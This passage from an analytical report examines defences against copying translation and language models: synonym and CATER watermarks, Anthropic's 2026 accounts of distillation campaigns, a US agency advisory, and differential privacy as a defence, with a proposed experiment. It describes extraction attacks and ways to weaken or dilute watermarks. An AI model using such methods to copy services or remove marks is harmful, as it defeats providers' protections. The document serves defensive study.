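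The sentence-level version of the 2011 method left no detectable trace, probably because a copy can't easily learn a pattern that depends on the whole sentence, while word choices are much easier to learn. Using more synonyms strengthened the evidence, because a model that wasn't copied would match the selected word less often. With five synonyms, the p-value fell below $10^{-18}$.

The synonym mark also survived in more realistic conditions. Copiers may send the service texts unlike its training data, but copies trained on TED talks or European law still used the selected word about 90% of the time. A copy that started from mBART, a model already trained extensively on unmarked text, also learned the mark, with no loss in BLEU. The mark remained detectable when only 10% of the copy's training data came from the service and the rest from human translators, whereas the 2011 method needed more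 than 20%.

BLEU probably understates the harm to customers, because changing one word hardly affects the score even when it changes the meaning. One marked translation mentions an "outstanding post-war plan" for uniting Europe where the unmarked one has "great", so it praises a plan that the original only describes as large. An example from a summarisation test has "a outstanding deal", which is wrong in both grammar and meaning.

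He and colleagues argue that this kind of mark is also easier to explain in court. With the 2011 method, the evidence from one sample translation is a count of 83 ones and 79 zeros. With the synonym mark, a judge can see that the suspected copy keeps using "outstanding" where other systems use "great".

### Hiding the mark in the grammar

The simple synonym mark is easy to notice because it makes some common words much rarer and their synonyms much more frequent. A copier can see which words have changed by comparing the service's translations with ordinary text. The spelling mark is even weaker, since a copier can remove it by using one spelling system throughout.

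*CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes the choice of word depend on the grammar around it. Suppose a service uses "region" and "area" equally often, and each follows an article such as "the" half the time and a pronoun such as "our" the other half. The owner could have it always write "region" after an article and "area" after a pronoun. Each word would still make up half the total, so someone who only counted the words would not notice the change. The owner, who knows the rule, could count them separately after articles and after pronouns, and find only one word in each context.

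To choose the rules, He and colleagues minimise

$$D\big(\hat P(w), P(w)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} D\big(\hat P(w \mid c), P(w \mid c)\big)$$

where $P$ gives the normal frequencies of a word $w$, $\hat P$ the marked ones, $D$ the distance between them, and $C$ the set of grammatical contexts. The first term keeps the overall frequencies close to normal. The second rewards a large change within each context, which makes the mark easier for the owner to detect.

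The rules can also depend on several neighbouring words. With 36 grammatical categories and three neighbours, there are 46,656 possible contexts, and most occur only a few times in a copier's data. If a context occurs three times and two words are equally common, the same word will by chance appear all three times in a quarter of cases. Even a copier who knows how CATER works would find a huge number of apparent rules, most of them accidental. The more detailed contexts weaken the owner's test, though in the experiments it could still tell marked copies from unmarked ones.

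On German-to-English translation, the test for CATER's mark gave a p-value below $10^{-7}$ for a copy trained entirely on CATER's output. The copy's BLEU score was 30.8, compared with 31.1 without the mark. He and colleagues also tried an existing tool that removes suspicious words from training data. It lowered the copy's score to 27.0, but the mark was still detectable, with a p-value below $10^{-5}$.

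However, CATER works only if more than half of the copy's training data is marked, because human translations in the rest tend to overwrite the pattern. This is a serious weakness, since a copier may well have some human translations. The simple synonym mark is harder to dilute in this way, but it is easy to spot.

### What a watermark can prove

A provider could also use a weak statistical test to accuse an innocent competitor. In their work on CATER, He and colleagues warn of this and suggest that judges require a p-value below $10^{-6}$. Several of their copies appear to miss that standard. When the service used mBART, they reported only that the p-values were below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for copies of three designs, and below $10^{-5}$ for the copy trained on TED talks. A longer test would usually give stronger evidence, because the p-value shrinks as the number of marked words grows.

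A convincing p-value still doesn't show who queried the service. Customers publish translations on their websites, and other developers collect web text to train their own models. A developer's model could pick up the mark this way even if the developer never used the service, especially if a 10% share of marked text is enough. The owner also can't test a copy that the copier never releases.

Differential privacy can even help the copier. In *δ-Steal*, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) used local differential privacy on the attacker's side to weaken language models' watermarks, and reported success rates of up to 96.95%.

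### Detecting copiers in 2026

The best recent evidence on detection concerns general language models, and none of the reported cases involved a dedicated translation product. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies had copied some of the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

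| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of software tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

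The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a usage limit on each account would probably not have stopped the campaigns. Anthropic says it recognised them from patterns across many accounts, including large numbers of similar requests aimed at a few valuable abilities. It outlined its response as better detection, stricter checks on new accounts, sharing information with other companies, and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training.

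In a September advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese AI developers, including the three Anthropic had named, of large-scale copying that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies advise AI companies to look for unusual accounts and patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

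Altering answers only for suspects would remove the main drawback of Wallace and colleagues' defence, because most customers would get normal translations and the service would need far less extra computing. But the agencies also report that copiers check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures. The provider will also sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who may never find out that a translation into a language they can't read was subtly altered. If the provider blocked their account instead, they would at least know and could complain.

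Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. The reported measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is an equivalent range. Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises, so the figures may miss campaigns that look like ordinary use.

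The measures can block honest customers' requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate is less than 0.1% and that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that Anthropic blocks. At that rate, a provider could wrongly block nearly 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

A translation provider would find it harder to get similar results. Anthropic can withhold the reasoning and still give customers a useful answer, but a translation service has to return the translation, which is what a copier needs. Copying would also be harder to detect. The campaigns against Claude used many similar requests aimed at a few specific abilities, while Wallace and colleagues copied Google's system with ordinary sentences that any customer might have sent. If their 4.5 million sentences were spread evenly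 over 24,000 accounts, each account would send fewer than 200.

A provider that identifies a copier has grounds to act under its terms of service. Anthropic said that the February campaigns violated its terms and its restrictions on where customers can use Claude. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the company had cut off known access points but had not announced any lawsuits. The US agencies also describe the copying as a breach of the companies' terms, but accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. A translation provider that forbids customers to train models on its output could close a copier's account or sue for breach of contract. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer who collects the same translations from public websites may never have accepted the provider's terms.

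## Does privacy noise hurt the copier more than the customer?

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists differential privacy as a defence against copying, alongside watermarks and the detection of unusual queries. But *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already argued that differential privacy shouldn't be expected to stop copying, because it hides individual records but not the model's general behaviour.

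Private training can lower the quality of a copy because it lowers the quality of the model being copied. This helps the owner only if the copy loses more quality than the service does. All the experiments that allow this comparison used classifiers, and in most of them the service lost more.

### Solving for a private model

Tramèr and colleagues studied online services that return a confidence value with each prediction. For logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, the confidence for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

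$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \beta)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \beta$$

where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $\beta$ are the model's parameters. Each answer gives the copier one linear equation. A model with $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ unknown parameters, so $d + 1$ random queries are almost always enough to find them all.

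Suppose a model has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. The copier doesn't know these numbers and sends three queries.

| Query | Confidence | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | the constant is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

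Now suppose the owner trains the model with DP-SGD, and the noise changes the weights to 1.6 and −1.3 and the constant to 0.7. The copier can still recover the new parameters exactly with the same three queries, because DP-SGD adds noise only during training and the finished model always gives the same answer to the same query. Customers and the copier therefore end up with the same, less accurate model.

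Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the point with an extreme case, a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero. Its output doesn't depend on any record, so it satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$, the strongest possible guarantee. The resulting model answers every query with a confidence of 0.5, so the copier can work out that all the parameters are zero.

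The attack also worked in practice. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's machine learning service and copied them through its public interface. They needed 650 queries to copy a classifier of handwritten digits, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

A translation service normally returns no confidence values, and its model has far too many parameters to recover by solving equations. But the argument doesn't depend on that method. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted categories, copying still worked, but took up to 100 times as many queries. For small neural networks, an average of about 108,000 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on 99% of test inputs.

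They suggested that an owner could apply differential privacy to the model's parameters instead of its training data. Any two models with slightly different parameters would then have to give nearly indistinguishable answers. They left open how this would work and how large the privacy budget would have to be. Boundary noise has a similar aim, but its protection weakens as a copier combines more answers.

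### Why noise might still slow a copier down

Few copiers recover a model exactly. Most train an approximation on a limited number of answers, so a defence could work by making the model harder to learn from those answers. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) argues that private training does this because the noise lowers the model's accuracy and smooths its decision boundaries, so that a copy made with a fixed number of queries falls further behind.

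The second part of this argument is doubtful, because a smoother boundary is usually easier to learn. *ML-Doctor* (2021), which compares several kinds of attack on image classifiers, also found that models that had memorised more of their training data were harder to copy, probably because the copier didn't have that data. Across the models tested, the success of membership inference had a correlation of −0.82 with that of copying. Private training reduces memorisation, so it might make a model easier to copy.

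A loss ratio makes it possible to compare the two sides. If private training lowers the service's score by $s$ and the copy's score by $c$, then

$$R = \frac{c}{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{change in the service's lead} = c - s = (R - 1)\,s$$

The service's lead over the copy grows when $R$ is above 1 and shrinks when $R$ is below 1. A negative $R$ means that the copy improved while the service got worse. Wallace and colleagues point out that a naive defence would lower both scores equally, for a ratio of 1. Their misleading translations lowered the copy's score by 1.8 BLEU points and the service's by 0.8, a ratio of about 2.3.

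### Copies of privately trained classifiers

Trieu and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify time series from the public FordA dataset, using DP-SGD with 11 levels of noise. Their attacker has taken over a device in the field and queries the model with the device's sensor readings and slightly altered versions of them. The attacker sees only the predicted category and trains a copy without privacy noise. Trieu and colleagues gave the attacker either 15% or 30% of the test data for queries and tested the original and the copy on the rest.

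The table shows some of the results for an attacker with 30%.

| Noise level σ | ε | Service's lead over the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least about 10,000 | 9.7 points |
| 0.5 | below 10 | 5.2 points |
| 1.0 | about 1 | 4.9 points |
| 2.0 | lower still | 2.4 points |

Over this range, the service's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 60%. Its lead over the copy shrank by 7.3 points, so the copy must have lost only about 5, for a loss ratio of roughly 0.4. For the attacker with 15%, the copy's accuracy fell from about 57% to 55%, for a ratio of about 0.2. Both ratios are estimates from rounded figures, but they are far below 1.

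The copies also had less accuracy to lose. FordA has two categories, so guessing would be right about half the time, and a copy at 57% accuracy has learned very little. But the result is similar if we count only accuracy above 50%. The service lost more than half of that accuracy, and the copy made with more queries lost about 40%.

Trieu and colleagues read their results more favourably. They conclude that differential privacy makes an attacker's queries less productive, and they recommend a moderate amount of noise because the service then keeps a useful lead over the copy. But going from the lowest noise levels to a moderate one made the service worse and also narrowed its lead. With the smaller query budget, they put the lead at about 10 points near σ = 0.5, while the accuracies they report for σ = 0.1 imply about 15.

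*ML-Doctor* uses four sets of images: celebrity faces (CelebA), clothing (FMNIST), everyday objects and animals (STL10), and faces of people of different ages (UTKFace). The table compares classifiers trained with and without DP-SGD. Agreement is the share of test images on which the copy and the service give the same answer.

| Dataset | ε | Service's accuracy, ordinary | Service's accuracy, private | Copy's agreement, ordinary | Copy's agreement, private |
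|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.1 | 70.6% | 65.4% | 80.3% | 90.3% |
| FMNIST | 8.4 | 90.3% | 83.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| STL10 | 8.8 | 51.6% | 34.7% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| UTKFace | 9.6 | 81.8% | 69.8% | 90.7% | 84.5% |

The service lost between 5 and 17 points of accuracy. Agreement fell by less than that on every dataset, and on CelebA it rose by 10 points. (Membership tests on the same private models were close to guessing, so the training did protect the data.)

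These figures don't give a true loss ratio, because agreement and accuracy are different measures. A copy that agrees more often with a less accurate service may not be any more accurate. But if private training made a model's behaviour much harder to learn, agreement should have fallen in every case.

Reduced memorisation could explain the CelebA result but not the STL10 one. The ordinary STL10 model had memorised the most, so private training should have made it easier to copy, yet agreement fell by 16 points. The private STL10 model was right only about a third of the time, and many of its mistakes may have been too irregular for a copy to learn. Private training may therefore make a model easier to copy by reducing memorisation, but harder to copy by adding irregular mistakes. Which effect is stronger may depend on how badly the noise damages the model.

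### Experiments that report only one side

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) reports the result most often favourable to private training. It presents an attack that needs few queries. From a public dataset, the attack selects the examples on which the copy's predictions are least certain, keeps a varied subset, and then prioritises those similar to earlier queries on which the copy and the original gave different answers. Using 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters, the attack copied a classifier of handwritten digits. The copy was right about 74% of the time, compared with about 91% for the original.

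When Karmakar and Basu trained the original with DP-SGD, at ε as low as 0.2, the copies were 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than a copy of the ordinary model. They call this a small loss. They don't give the accuracy of the private originals, so the loss ratio is unknown. It would be well above 1 if an original lost one point of accuracy, but below 1 if it lost ten.

They also tried adding noise to the answers. With the letters as queries, the copy's accuracy fell by around 10% at ε = 2 and ε = 8, and by much more at ε = 0.25. With photographs of animals and vehicles as queries, noise at ε = 8 had almost no effect. Customers would receive the same noisy answers as the copier, but the paper doesn't measure how much worse the service would be for them.

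*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) studied services that explain their predictions, for example by listing the inputs that mattered most or the values at which the prediction is likely to change. These explanations help customers understand a decision, but a copier can also use them to choose the next query. *AUTOLYCUS* used them to copy a simple flower classifier with 100 queries, compared with 644 for the equation-solving attack.

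Adding noise to the training data, at ε between 1 and 1.1, had no significant effect on the model's decision boundaries and didn't stop the copying. Adding noise to the explanations instead, at ε = 1, helped the copier, apparently because the distorted explanations led to more varied queries.

Stronger noise could prevent copying, but Oksuz and colleagues say it damaged the explanations more than it damaged the attack. Some explanations gave mathematically impossible boundaries. This implies a loss ratio below 1, although they give no figures and the loss is in the explanations, not the predictions. The finding has little direct bearing on translation services, which don't normally explain their word choices.

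### An experiment on translation

Nobody appears to have published a test of a copying attack on a privately trained translation model. Private training is new to translation, and Igamberdiev and colleagues found no earlier work that used DP-SGD to train translation models. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark covers ten defences, including watermarks, misleading answers and query detectors, but not private training.

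The existing BLEU scores limit the possible benefit. With Poisson sampling and ε = 5, the German–English model fell from 36.2 BLEU to 7.2, a loss of 29 points. A copy of the ordinary model would score about 36 at best, so it could lose at most 36 points, and the ratio of the copy's loss to the service's couldn't exceed about 1.2. The ratio could be much higher only where private training does less damage to the service.

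A useful experiment would therefore start from a public translation model and fine-tune it on a smaller private collection, such as customer conversations:

1. Train the same model without privacy and at ε = 10, 5 and 1, with several random seeds each. Plant the same canaries in the training data every time.
2. Send the same source sentences to every service, with budgets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million sentences, and train copies on the answers with identical settings.
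3. Score each service and copy against human translations of new sentences, using BLEU and a newer measure such as COMET.
4. Measure inter-system BLEU between each service and its copy, and canary exposure in both.

The experiment also needs an ordinary service made deliberately worse, for example by stopping its training early, so that its BLEU score matches that of one of the private services. If copies of the two services lose the same amount of quality, the copier is just learning from a worse model and the noise gives no extra protection. Another service should be trained with clipped gradients but no noise, because clipping alone can change what a model learns.

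Inter-system BLEU would need a new baseline at each value of ε. Two private models trained with different random noise may resemble each other less than two ordinary models do, so a low score between a private service and its copy might not mean that the copying failed.

Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason to test more than one kind of copier. Antidistillation sampling reduced the quality of copies made by a method that writes its own follow-up questions, but had little effect on copies trained directly on the answers. For translation, one copier could start from scratch and another from a public translation model. The public model's earlier training might help the second copier correct some of the service's mistakes, which would lower the loss ratio.

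The canaries would test whether the privacy guarantee a copy inherits has a measurable effect. A copier who never submits anything like the planted sentences would probably learn nothing about them from any of the services, so in one version of the test the copier should submit the opening words of each canary. Copies of the ordinary service might then show some exposure, and copies of the private services should show less as ε falls.

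Suppose the ordinary service scores 36 BLEU and its copy 35.5, and private training lowers the service to 33. If the copy falls to 32.5, the ratio of its loss to the service's is 1, and the service still leads by half a point. If the copy falls to 31, the ratio is 1.5 and the lead grows to two points. But the service would have lost three points to extend its lead by 1.5, while the misleading translations extended it by one point and lowered the service's score by only 0.8. An owner concerned only with copying would do better with the misleading translations.

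A ratio near or below 1 seems most likely. Private training mainly prevents a model from learning rare details, while copiers mostly learn general patterns from ordinary sentences. If the noise also causes irregular mistakes, a copy trained on many translations may not learn some of those mistakes, as probably happened when specialised copies outperformed Google and Bing.

### What a copy is worth beside free models

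A copy is useful only if it is better than the models a copier can get without copying. A copy of Google's Nepali–English service easily beat them in 2020, but copiers now have better free alternatives, such as Qwen3-8B and Google's own TranslateGemma. TranslateGemma was trained partly on Gemini's translations, so developers can already legally get a model that was taught by one of Google's stronger models.

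The survey by de Gibert and colleagues still put proprietary language models ahead of open ones in late 2025. But it doesn't test current commercial services against the best open models, so the remaining gap is hard to measure. The gap is probably largest for languages with little data and for specialised vocabulary.

Even a close copy may differ from the original in ways that matter to its users. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) compared copies that matched their target about equally well on tasks with tables, medical images and text. The copies varied considerably in other respects, including how fairly they treated different groups. In translation, two copies with the same inter-system BLEU might differ in how they handle gender or uncommon terms, so a copier would have to test for these differences before relying on either.

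Private training can reduce a copy's value by removing the service's quality advantage over free models. Suppose a service is three BLEU points ahead of the best free model, and private training lowers its score by three points. With a loss ratio of 1, a copy that had been almost as good as the service is now slightly worse than the free model. Copiers then have no reason to make it, but customers who care about quality have no reason to pay for the service either.

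Privacy noise is a particular risk for a service fine-tuned on a client's documents, because the service's advantage may lie mostly in rare product names and technical terms. If strict privacy keeps the model from learning those terms, neither a copier nor the client can get them from its translations.
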